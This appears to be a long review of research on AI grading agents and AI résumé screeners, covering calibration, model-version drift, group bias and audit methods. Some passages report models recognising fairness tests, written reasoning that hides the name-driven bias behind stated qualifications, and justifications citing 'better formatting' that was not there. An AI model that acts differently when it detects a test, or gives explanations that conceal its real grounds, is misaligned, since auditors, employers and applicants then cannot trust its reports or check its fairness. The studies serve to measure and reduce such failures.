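One remedy is to have a person check every paper near a cut score. Under the grading rules, the agent had to flag any total within two marks of a cut score, and it flagged 46 of the 60 papers, mostly for this reason. With cut scores at 10, 14 and 17, the rule covers every total from 8 to 19. A narrower rule would not help much. About 95% of the agent's totals should fall between 0.7 marks below the instructor's and 2 marks above, and a rule based on those limits would still cover most totals between 9 and 19. AlGhamdi examined every report before recording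 any grade, which was sensible but used up some of the time the agent had saved.

### Sub-agents that never compare notes

The ten sub-agents used the same model and the same rubric, but a rubric leaves some questions open, such as whether an answer that only implies the right point deserves half a mark. A sub-agent that resolves such a question generously may do so for its whole batch. A student's grade then depends partly on which batch the paper was in.

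AlGhamdi did not compare the sub-agents with one another. The closest evidence comes from the second grading, when new sub-agents regraded the 15 papers. The average difference of 0.78 marks includes random variation as well as any difference between sub-agents, so the typical difference between them was probably modest. With so few papers, though, one unusually harsh or lenient batch could easily go unnoticed.

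The lead agent could test directly whether its sub-agents grade to the same standard by putting the same two papers in all ten batches, which would add only 18 gradings. A sub-agent with a different standard would tend to score both papers higher or lower than the others did. Teams of human graders need similar checks, since the gap between two graders' scores on the computer-vision exam also depended heavily on who the graders were.

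Another option is to let the agents confer. In *ProofPaths* (2026), a system for assessing students' reasoning, three agents grade the same solution, one for correctness, one for rigour and one for the risk of giving unearned credit. Each then reads the other two reviews and revises its own. This might catch a careless reading, but it takes six reviews per student instead of one. It also doesn't compare students' solutions with each other, so it would not by itself keep the standard the same across a class.

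### Grading in one long conversation

When a teacher pastes one assignment after another into the same chat, the model's input for each new assignment also contains the earlier work and the grades it gave. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, tested whether this history affects the grades. They collected 180 reports on research papers from a graduate software engineering course and used the first 50. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast graded each report separately, then all 50 in one conversation in alphabetical order of file name, and then all 50 in another conversation in reverse order. The researchers ran each version three times and averaged the grades.

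Grades from the continuing conversations differed significantly from the separate grades in both orders (p < 0.001). Reversing the order did not significantly change the overall level of the grades (p = 0.151), but it did change how students ranked against one another. The intraclass correlation between the two orders was only 0.53, and their correlations with separate grading were 0.37 and 0.51. When Grok repeated the separate grading of all 180 reports, the lowest correlation was 0.67, so ordinary variation between runs does not seem to explain the whole effect.

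Zhou and colleagues conclude that history moves the grades away from human standards, but their evidence is thin. They looked at how many of the reports with the lowest human grades were also in the model's bottom fifth. Their percentages work out to 5 of 12 with separate grading, and 4 and 3 of 12 with history. Differences this small could easily be chance. The experiment also used only one model.

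Human graders can drift as well, and AlGhamdi marked the 35 papers within 48 hours to limit this. With a model, the easy fix is to start a new session, and Zhou and colleagues recommend doing so for each batch. AlGhamdi's sub-agents worked in roughly this way, so each had a history of up to five papers. Starting a new session for every paper would remove the history. The model might still interpret the rubric differently from one paper to the next, but no group of students would share the same unfavorable reading.

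### Replacing the model

Changing the model can have a much larger effect than either of these. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models grade 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. The comparison covered 22 rubric items worth 100 points in total.

| Model | Average difference from teaching assistants | Correlation with teaching assistants |
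|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −48.1 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −41.2 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −40.9 | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | −26.9 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −21.3 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −10.2 | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (50 projects) | −6.3 | 0.46 |

Switching a course's grader from Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-6 Sol would lower the average project grade by about 38 points, even if the students' work stayed the same. The gaps between the models' grades and the assistants' grades are harder to interpret, because the models used a slightly modified rubric and had no record of whether each student's code ran, and the assistants may have been lenient with beginners. The rubric and the missing records are less likely to explain the differences among the seven models, since all of them worked under the same conditions.

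Running one model several times would not reveal these differences. In a separate test on AI-written projects, Alexander found that three scores from the same model for the same project differed by about 4 points on average. The models' average scores for the same set of projects ranged from 55% to 78%.

A newer version of the same model can also change the grading standard. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the average score by 45 points, and moving from 4.5 to 4.6 lowered it by 133. A school that made the second change between two tests could easily mistake the drop for a decline in its students' writing.

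### Ranking students well at the wrong level

Claude Opus 5.5's scores had the highest correlation with the teaching assistants' scores, yet they were 41 points lower. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to the teaching assistants' average but was the worst at ranking the projects. This is possible because correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. Ranking two projects only requires identifying the better one, but scoring them at the right level also requires the course's standard for what earns a 70. Teaching assistants can learn that standard from past work and from one another, but it may not be written in the rubric.

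Sunkavalli found the same pattern in the Brazilian essays. The 12 models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. Trained people's averages are much closer together. On four sets of American school essays, the average scores of two human scorers differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while those of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%.

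How much this matters depends on what the school does with the scores. A model that marks everyone 40 points too low could still help choose a prizewinner, but it would fail much of the class if the school kept its usual pass mark.

### Checking the calibration

The basic check is for a teacher to mark a sample of the class's work before seeing the agent's scores, as AlGhamdi did. The average difference between the two sets of scores shows whether the agent marks too high or too low, and the correlation shows how closely its ranking matches the teacher's. A sample that includes weak, average and strong work is more useful, because the agent's error may vary with the quality of the work. Twenty papers were enough to show that AlGhamdi's agent scored higher than the teacher, but the plausible range for the average difference was still 0.35 to 1.01 marks.

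When the model changes, the teacher can have the new version score the same sample and compare the two sets of scores. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays would usually have been enough to detect four of the five version changes. The smallest change, of 19 points, needed about 100 essays. The teacher cannot always stay with the old version, as one provider withdrew a model partway through Sunkavalli's study. This is one reason to record which version produced each score.

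An average can miss some of the worst changes in a model's grading after an update. Zhang and Yang (2026) found this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* when they compared how old and new versions of three models scored research proposals. After one update, Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote specific comments on each. Gemma's new version scored weak proposals lower and strong ones higher than the old version did, so adding a fixed number of points would not have restored the old scores.

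Zhang and Yang propose that an organisation run a trial of about 200 scores before switching to a new version, and check the results in a fixed order. If the new version barely distinguishes between pieces of work, the organisation should not use it. If it changes the ranking by more than the old version's own random variation, the organisation should rescore everything with the new version or keep the old one. If the new version only scores higher or lower overall, a correction may be enough. They tested this on research proposals, so the thresholds may need adjusting for student work.

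Correcting a model's average score helps, but it doesn't make individual scores reliable. With a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays, 56% of the essays passed on the human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct the model's average, which cut that share to 10%. But the share that failed on the human scores and passed on the model's rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of all the essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark.

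## Do AI graders and hiring screeners treat groups differently?

A model can give a class the right average score while marking some groups of students too low and others too high. Raising or lowering every score by the same amount would not fix this, and nobody would notice it without comparing the groups. A model that screens job applicants can have the same problem.

A gap between two groups' scores does not prove that the scorer is biased, because the groups' work may differ. Grading studies usually account for this by measuring the AI's scores against human scores for the same work. Hiring studies more often change only one cue to the applicant's background in an application, such as the name.

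### Essay scores and first language

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested Google's Gemma 3 model on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test that universities use in admissions. Speakers of each of 11 first languages had written 1,100 of the essays. Gayed had trained the model further on 480 human-scored essays about two other questions, and it scored each test essay from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. ETS, whose raters also scored the TOEFL essays, has released only a low, medium or high band for each one.

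The model put 78% of the essays in the same band as the human raters, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.70, and did about equally well on all eight essay questions. Within each band, though, it gave higher scores to essays by speakers of German, French, Spanish and Italian than to essays by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The gap was 0.33 points among the medium essays, 0.30 among the high ones and 0.21 among the low ones. The 11 languages ranked in nearly the same order in every band, so random error probably doesn't explain the gap.

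The gap changed the outcome for many essays. Among essays that ETS rated low, the model placed 52% of those by the European group in a higher band, but only 34% of those by the East Asian group. Among essays that ETS rated high, it placed 79% of those by the European group in the high band, and 56% of those by the East Asian group.

This still doesn't show that the model was biased. The medium band covers scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and the two groups may be spread across it differently. ETS rated 61% of the German speakers' essays high, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' medium essays are probably closer to the top of the band, where a fair scorer would also give higher scores.

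To estimate roughly how much of the gap this explains, we can assume that each group's human scores follow a bell curve that fits its share of essays in each band. A scorer that matched the human scores exactly would then produce a gap of about 0.1 points in the medium band, up to 0.2 in the high band and almost none in the low band. The actual gaps were larger, which suggests some bias. But the human scores also contain errors. A low score is more likely to be too harsh when the writer comes from a stronger group, so a model that scored the essay accurately would seem to favour that group. We would need ETS's original half-point scores or a second set of human ratings to settle whether the model is biased, but the public data include neither.

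Gayed did rule out the mix of languages in the training essays as an explanation. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of those essays (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers lower than average for their band and Spanish speakers higher. Gayed also cites a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, in which a version of GPT-3.5 overrated German speakers' essays more than those of three other groups. That suggests the pattern is not limited to Gemma, but the essays came from the same collection, so the same doubt about the bands applies.

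### Strong science answers by English learners

Science tests offer a cleaner comparison, because the quality of a student's English is not supposed to count. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers short written answers from California's eighth-grade science test, which people had scored 0, 1 or 2. The researchers trained a separate scoring engine for each of five questions, using BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model.

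English learners wrote about 14% of the answers, and on a typical question fewer than 4% of their answers earned a 2. An engine's training data therefore includes very few strong answers written by English learners. The five questions had about 200,000 answers each, but the researchers trained each engine on only about 1,400 because most questions have far fewer answers.

On all five questions, the gap between the two groups' shares of top scores was wider in the engine's scores than in the human ones, by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3% to 9% of the human gap. Even a difference this small could affect a large share of the English learners who deserve a top score, because there are few of them. If 4% of English learners deserve a top score and the engine gives it to 2.8%, it has in effect denied it to three in ten of those who deserve it. This measure can't show whether that happened,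 because the gap would also widen if the engine gave too many top scores to everyone else.

Wang and colleagues attribute engines' errors on strong answers by English learners to the way the engines are trained. Training reduces the average error over all answers, and these answers make up less than 1% of the total, so getting them wrong barely raises the average. As a result, an engine can learn to treat fluent English as a sign of scientific knowledge.

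To reduce the bias, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite other students' strong answers in the style of English learners. Adding 20 of these artificial answers to the training set narrowed the excess gap on four of the five questions, in one case from 1.35 points to 0.50, and hardly changed overall accuracy. The excess gap grew slightly on the remaining question. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the improvement is less certain on questions where the engine's bias was initially small.

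### Writing style as a hidden cue

A general-purpose model that marks without such training does not depend on a small sample of past answers, but its marks may still depend on writing style. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three ways meant to keep its content the same: one with grammar mistakes, one in informal language, and one with phrasing typical of a non-native speaker.

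Two models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, scored every version from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to ignore grammar, spelling and style, and specifically not to penalise informal or non-standard English. They did so anyway in the essays:

| Change to the essay | Points lost with Llama 3.3 | Points lost with Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
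| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 combinations of model, subject and style showed a statistically significant penalty, which was 0.40 points. This makes sense because informal wording, as in "boom x = 4", doesn't change the solution.

In most courses a teacher may reasonably take marks off an essay for slang. But the models kept doing so after being told not to, which is worrying because a teacher can't rely on an instruction to make them grade only the argument. How much worse this is than human marking is unknown, because the study has one human score per question and none for the rewritten versions. People may find it hard to ignore style too. It is also difficult to make an essay informal without weakening its argument a little.

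Sometimes the software tells the model a student's background directly, in a profile meant to personalise feedback. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on the same 600 eighth-grade essays while varying the description of the writer. When the prompt described the student as Black or Hispanic, as an English learner or as having a learning disability, the models often gave more praise and less substantive criticism. Names alone had weaker and less consistent effects.

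Earlier research found the same habit in teachers, who tend to overpraise minority students and hold back criticism. The models may have picked it up from human writing. Tan and colleagues studied comments, not scores, but students who get less criticism of an essay have less chance to improve it. The researchers tested GPT-4o and older or smaller models, so current models may behave differently.

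### Testing a hiring model with paired résumés

Economists have long tested employers with paired-résumé audits, in which they send invented applications that are identical except for the name. If applicants with names common among White Americans get more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans, their qualifications can't be the reason. Researchers call these names White-coded and Black-coded because a name only suggests a person's race. It can also suggest social class, and the method can't fully separate the effects of race and class.

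In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of applicants for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered only "yes" or "no" to a callback.

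Most pairs reveal nothing, because the model gives both applicants the same answer. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It chose only the White-coded applicant in 953 of them and only the Black-coded applicant in 443. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names. The later models either had no clear gap or favoured Black-coded names:

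| Model | Advantage for White-coded names (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −1.04 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.01 |

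Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-oss-120b also had no significant gap. The results for Gemini and Grok are weak because they lose significance after a correction for testing 14 models.

Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes other audits that mostly found a preference for women, including one that covered 22 models and 70 professions. It also cites a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the masculine or feminine slant of the job advertisement, so the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is worded.

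Gao and colleagues take their human baseline from an experiment that sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They report its result as a 1.6-point gap in favour of White-coded names. Most of the later models had a smaller gap, in the opposite direction. The comparison is only approximate, because real employers call back few applicants, and a 1.6-point gap matters more when the usual callback rate is 10% than when it is 50%.

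Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models less biased first overshot and then came closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and with only one model from 2023, their evidence about the earlier period is limited.

A gap in how a model treats groups may also do more harm than a gap of the same size among human recruiters. Recruiters differ, so an applicant whom one undervalues can do better elsewhere. If many employers use the same model, the applicant faces the same preference each time. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) reports worrying patterns of this sort from what it calls the first large-scale study of hiring algorithms in real use. Laboratory audits test one decision at a time, so they can't detect these patterns.

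### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Regulators tend to look at the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Under the four-fifths rule, a rough screening test from American employment regulators, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* notes that the federal government withdrew in January 2025 its guidance on AI in hiring, but that the discrimination laws have not changed. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

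In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) had models judge identical profiles under names that suggested different races and genders. In one test, Claude Sonnet advanced 64.6% of applicants with Black women's names, the highest rate of any group, and 50.0% of those with White men's names. The impact ratio is 0.500/0.646, or 0.774, which fails the four-fifths rule.

The small counts make this failure less convincing. The test ran each of 24 profiles twice, so each group received 48 decisions, and the rates correspond to 31 and 24 applicants advanced. Advancing one more applicant with a White man's name would have raised the ratio to 25/31, or 0.806, and the model would have passed. The rule doesn't account for sample size, so a small audit can easily fail a fair system or pass an unfair one.

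The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. A gap of two percentage points gives a ratio of 0.96 if the rates are 50% and 48%, but 0.80 if they are 10% and 8%. An American experiment published in 2004 shows the same effect. White-coded names got 50% more callbacks than Black-coded names, an impact ratio of about 0.67, although the difference was only about 3.2 percentage points.

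Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes a study in which the impact ratio showed some disparities but was too imprecise to support firm conclusions. The researchers then compared paired applications and found subtle but persistent differences. Pairing helps because both versions of an application have the same strengths and weaknesses, so these cancel out.

### How large a gap would chance produce?

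Some difference in scores is normal even with paired applications, because a model may give the same résumé 71 on one run and 74 on the next. An auditor has to know how large these random differences are before attributing a gap to the applicants' names.

AgentFairBench uses six groups of names: White, Black and Hispanic, each male and female. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues measured the spread between the highest and lowest of a profile's six scores and compared it with the difference between two runs of the same profile. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they mistook for a substantial disparity before working out why that was wrong.

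In fact, six random numbers are usually more spread out than two. If F(x) is the probability that a score is at most x, the expected spread of k random scores is:

E[Rₖ] = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

The expression in brackets is the probability that x falls between the lowest and highest of the k scores. For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected spread is 1.128 standard deviations with two scores and 2.534 with six. That is a ratio of 2.25, so chance accounts for nearly all of the 2.4 in the draft. For example, if a model's scores for the same résumé have a standard deviation of 2 points, two runs will differ by about 2.3 points on average, and six will span about 5.1. The ratio keeps rising with the number of groups, reaching 2.73 for ten.

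The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. If a model randomly accepts a résumé 10% of the time, two runs will give different results 18% of the time, but six runs will include both a yes and a no 47% of the time, or 2.6 times as often.

The correction compares the spread across six groups with the spread across six random scores. It reduced the number of comparisons in the benchmark that seemed to exceed the noise from 32 of 40 to 10. Those 10 came from conditions in which the model repeated itself so exactly that there was almost no noise to compare with.

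A small, consistent preference could exist even when the spread looks normal, so Morla and colleagues also ran a second test. They repeatedly shuffled the group labels within each profile and checked whether the real averages differed more than the shuffled ones. Four of 34 comparisons, all in hiring, remained significant after correction for multiple testing. White men's names had the lowest average in all four, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. The direction is less certain than those four results suggest, because Black men's names had the lowest average in one of two other comparisons that narrowly missed significance.

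AgentFairBench made every decision with a single model call and ran no tools, so it did not test agents in the full sense. In one version the model simulated a discussion between an advocate and a sceptical reviewer, and in another it could request more information but received none. More elaborate instructions did not steadily increase the disparities. A real agent might search for the applicant online or choose which attachments to open, and the benchmark can't show whether those steps would add bias.

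### Why audits disagree

Published audits of language models have found bias against minority applicants, bias in their favour and no bias at all. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that some of this variation reflects real differences between models. Findings on caste in India are also mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* cites one study in which models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, and another that changed names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect. But much of the disagreement seems to come from how researchers ask the question.

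In one common test design, the model must pick one of two applicants. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) used this design to test nine models on 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney. The résumés differed only in a section on activities and interests, which suggested that the applicant was Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese. When the models had to choose, the selection ratio in comparisons with Anglo applicants was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so for at least 94% of pairs, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

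A model that rates two applicants as equal must still pick one in a forced choice. Many models picked whichever came first. They also tended to prefer a résumé with the extra section over one without it, whatever the section said. Chen and Xiao therefore treat the 0.39 as a product of the test. The forced-choice result is a poor measure of prejudice, but I think it may still show a risk in using models this way. An employer with a single interview slot also has to break ties, and if it makes a model do so, the model's arbitrary preferences will affect real people.

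In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) compared several formats by sending 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions or ranked four applicants, with ties allowed. None of the 36 comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, without which one or two would be expected to look significant by chance. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the estimated gap between Black-coded and White-coded names was 0.2 points, with a plausible range within about half a point of zero.

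An applicant's place on the list mattered about as much as the name, and possibly more. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places on average. In standard deviations, this was about twice the largest difference between racial groups, though the estimates were too uncertain to show that it was larger. Auditors who always list one group first could mistake this effect for racial bias. Vohra and Ravikiran found a similar problem in one of their side tests, where a gap of 0.32 points shrank to 0.01 once they accounted for the groups having been attached to different applications.

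Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models earlier requests and asked what they were for. The models described 89% of the requests that contained four identical applications under different names as tests of bias or fairness, compared with only 2% of those in which the applications varied in quality. The identical applications always ended in ties, but so did applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. Because they always end in ties, such tests can't show how a model treats applicants who are similar but not identical.

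The large audits are more consistent than they first appear. Given a simple prompt, recent models usually show either no racial gap or a small one in favour of Black-coded names. But all these audits used short prompts, and an employer's prompt may contain much more.

### Bias that appears in realistic settings

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested what happens when a prompt looks more like a real employer's. They first had models screen real résumés under different names in a simple setup, with a prompt that warned against discrimination. The differences between groups were close to zero.

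They then kept the warnings and added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points. With details about Meta, for example, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

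It was hard to predict which prompts would cause the problem. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks suspected the phrases about diversity in Meta's description, but removing them made little difference. All the main tests included a warning against bias, so they don't show whether the warnings contributed to the overcorrection.

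The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. The model justified these decisions by the applicant's qualifications and never mentioned race or gender. A recruiter or applicant who read one of these explanations would see no reason to object, because the bias shows up only when someone runs the same résumé again under another name.

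Removing names from résumés helps less than one might expect. Karvonen and Marks took the names off some résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The open-weight models tended to favour applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. In Chen and Xiao's study, models identified an applicant's background from activities and interests about 76% of the time, even though every résumé listed English as the only language. When the cues were explicit, they always identified it. When the cues were subtle, they did so between 9% and 69% of the time, depending on the model. Background seemed to have almost no effect on scores, which differed between groups by less than 0.13 points out of 100. But most of the models shortlisted every applicant, so the test had little chance of finding an effect on shortlisting.

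Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model itself. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to race or gender. They found these patterns by comparing the average numbers for different groups. While the model processed a résumé, they shifted its numbers along each pattern to the midpoint between the groups. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the four models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

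The method requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model can't use it. That employer can still run a paired audit with its own full prompt, job description and cut score, and repeat it when any of them changes. The models in this study are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less sensitive to context. But Vohra and Ravikiran's reassuring results came from minimal prompts, so they don't show whether this is true.

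### Age and disability

Tests based on names mostly measure race and gender. Gao and colleagues gave both applicants in a pair the same age, AgentFairBench's profiles have no age field, and Karvonen and Marks tested neither age nor disability. A model could pass all of these audits and still reject older or disabled applicants unfairly. A lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of screening software, alleges age discrimination, among other grounds.

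Age is also harder to test. An auditor can change the name on a résumé without changing the qualifications, but an older applicant normally has an earlier graduation date and more years of work. If the two résumés show the same experience, the older applicant seems to have a gap, and if their experience differs, the applicants are not equally qualified.

The evidence on age so far is indirect and mixed. The National's *Concern grows over AI ageism in recruitment* (2026) describes a test by Alysia Blackham of Melbourne Law School. When she asked ChatGPT to recommend people with enthusiasm and new ideas for the technology industry, it suggested groups aged 21 to 45. *BiasLab* (2026), by contrast, asked ten models whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers, and nine leaned towards older workers. Neither test had a model screen actual applications, and a model's answer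 to a general question may not predict how it screens résumés.

A third study suggests that age and gender interact. According to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, researchers had ChatGPT write résumés for 54 occupations, about 17,300 for each gender. It made the women younger and less experienced than the men, then gave the women's résumés lower scores on a scale of 1 to 100. Some of that gap may reflect the experience ChatGPT left out, but a woman who uses a chatbot to draft her résumé could be at a disadvantage before any screening begins.

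Human recruiters are not a high standard for fair treatment of older applicants. Pursuit's *Over 45 and looking for a job?* cites a 2025 survey of Australian human-resources staff in which 18% said they were not open at all to hiring people aged 65 or over, and nearly a quarter considered workers aged 51 to 55 "older". The survey measured stated attitudes, so we can't use it to determine whether a model would reject more or fewer older applicants than a recruiter would.

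At least one study has tested directly for disability bias. Many employers invite applicants to say whether they have a disability, usually to monitor diversity. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave models candidates with the same gender, race, qualifications and experience, and varied only this answer. The models consistently favoured candidates who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to answer.

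An employer can easily prevent this problem by keeping the diversity form away from the model, but other clues are harder to remove. According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), deleting the disability label does not protect disabled applicants, because a system can infer a disability from other information. A long gap in employment might be one such clue, and an employer may have legitimate reasons to ask about it. An audit could test this by submitting otherwise identical applications with gaps of different lengths, with and without an explanation.

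## Do AI hiring screeners respond to qualifications or to presentation?

A screener can treat every group alike and still choose badly. One that picked applicants at random would pass most bias audits, and one that rewarded polished writing might too. An employer also needs to know whether the screener is valid, meaning that its decisions depend on applicants' qualifications.

A screener's validity is hard to check on real applicants, because nobody knows for certain which of two people would have done the job better. Past hiring decisions aren't a reliable standard either, since recruiters make mistakes. Researchers therefore write résumés whose correct order they know in advance. They take a résumé that meets a job's requirements and delete only the evidence for one requirement. The screener should rate the original higher than the edited version. If it rates them the same, it has missed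 something the employer asked for.

### Adding and removing qualifications

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 186 real job advertisements. For each job, they had Claude and Gemini models write a résumé with exactly the required qualifications. They made weaker versions by removing one to three of those qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. Nine models then compared the résumés in pairs, choosing one or declaring a tie. The ranges below cover the résumés written by the two models.

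| Model | Chose the stronger résumé, one qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The first column probably matters more, because many applicants for a competitive job have nearly the same qualifications. Larger and newer models did better, so current models may well improve on these figures.

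For most models, more than 80% of errors were false ties rather than choices of the weaker résumé. Castleman and colleagues consider a tie the safer mistake because a person can review the case, but that is true only if the employer has someone to do it. Some models also struggled to recognise real ties. When two software engineers' résumés differed only in wording and in cues to race and gender, Gemini 2.5 Pro declared a tie 99% of the time, but Gemma 3 12B did so only 37% of the time. Models sometimes justified picking one résumé by citing "better formatting" when the formatting was much the same.

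Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average when the researchers used real résumés from an online forum. GPT-5 dropped from 94% to 87%, and Llama 3.3 from 72% to 43%. The test is also easier than real hiring because one applicant always has everything the other has and something more. Recruiters often have to weigh one person's longer experience against another's better technical skills, and a model could do very well on this test but still make that trade-off badly.

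### The same qualifications, presented differently

A separate test keeps the qualifications fixed and changes how the résumé presents them. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each of 17 occupations. They wrote each résumé in five forms: bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and text with the kind of damage that occurs when software extracts it from a document. They removed five of the 510 versions because these failed an automatic check that the facts had been preserved.

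The models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores within each pair. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78% of pairs. But converting both résumés in a pair from bullet points to another format changed the result 30% of the time. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 64% and 41%.

These rates exaggerate the problem somewhat. About a fifth of the comparisons were between equally qualified candidates, where a move from a tie to a narrow preference counts as a change. Even if Llama's result changed in all of these, it must also have changed in more than a tenth of the comparisons between unequal candidates. Some changes also corrected an earlier mistake. The models were all small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the best commercial systems.

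A simple keyword-matching method changed its result only 4% of the time, but it identified the stronger candidate in just 49% of pairs.

### Six ways of asking for the verdict

Roy and colleagues used the add-and-remove method to compare the six formats described earlier, which range from a shortlist-or-reject answer to a ranking of four. Each of their 14 jobs had one baseline résumé, seven versions with required qualifications removed and seven with preferred ones added, for a total of 210 résumés. Four open-weight models judged every résumé 20 times.

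The table shows in how many of the 14 jobs the average judgment became less favourable after the researchers removed required qualifications.

| Model | Shortlist-or-reject, one removed | Shortlist-or-reject, three removed | Score from 0 to 100, one removed | Score from 0 to 100, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
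| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

Scores clearly track qualifications better than verdicts do, but the table slightly overstates how well. It counts any fall in the average score, however small, and random drift alone would produce a fall in about seven of the 14 jobs. A fall also makes no difference to the applicant unless it crosses the cut score. MiniMax's average score for a backend engineer's résumé dropped from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed, but the model still shortlisted the weaker résumé every time.

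The models also gave different weight to the same qualifications. For the same job, removing the evidence of SQL lowered the score by about 20 points with GPT-OSS and 4 with DeepSeek. Removing the evidence of automated testing, another requirement, raised DeepSeek's score by about 2 points.

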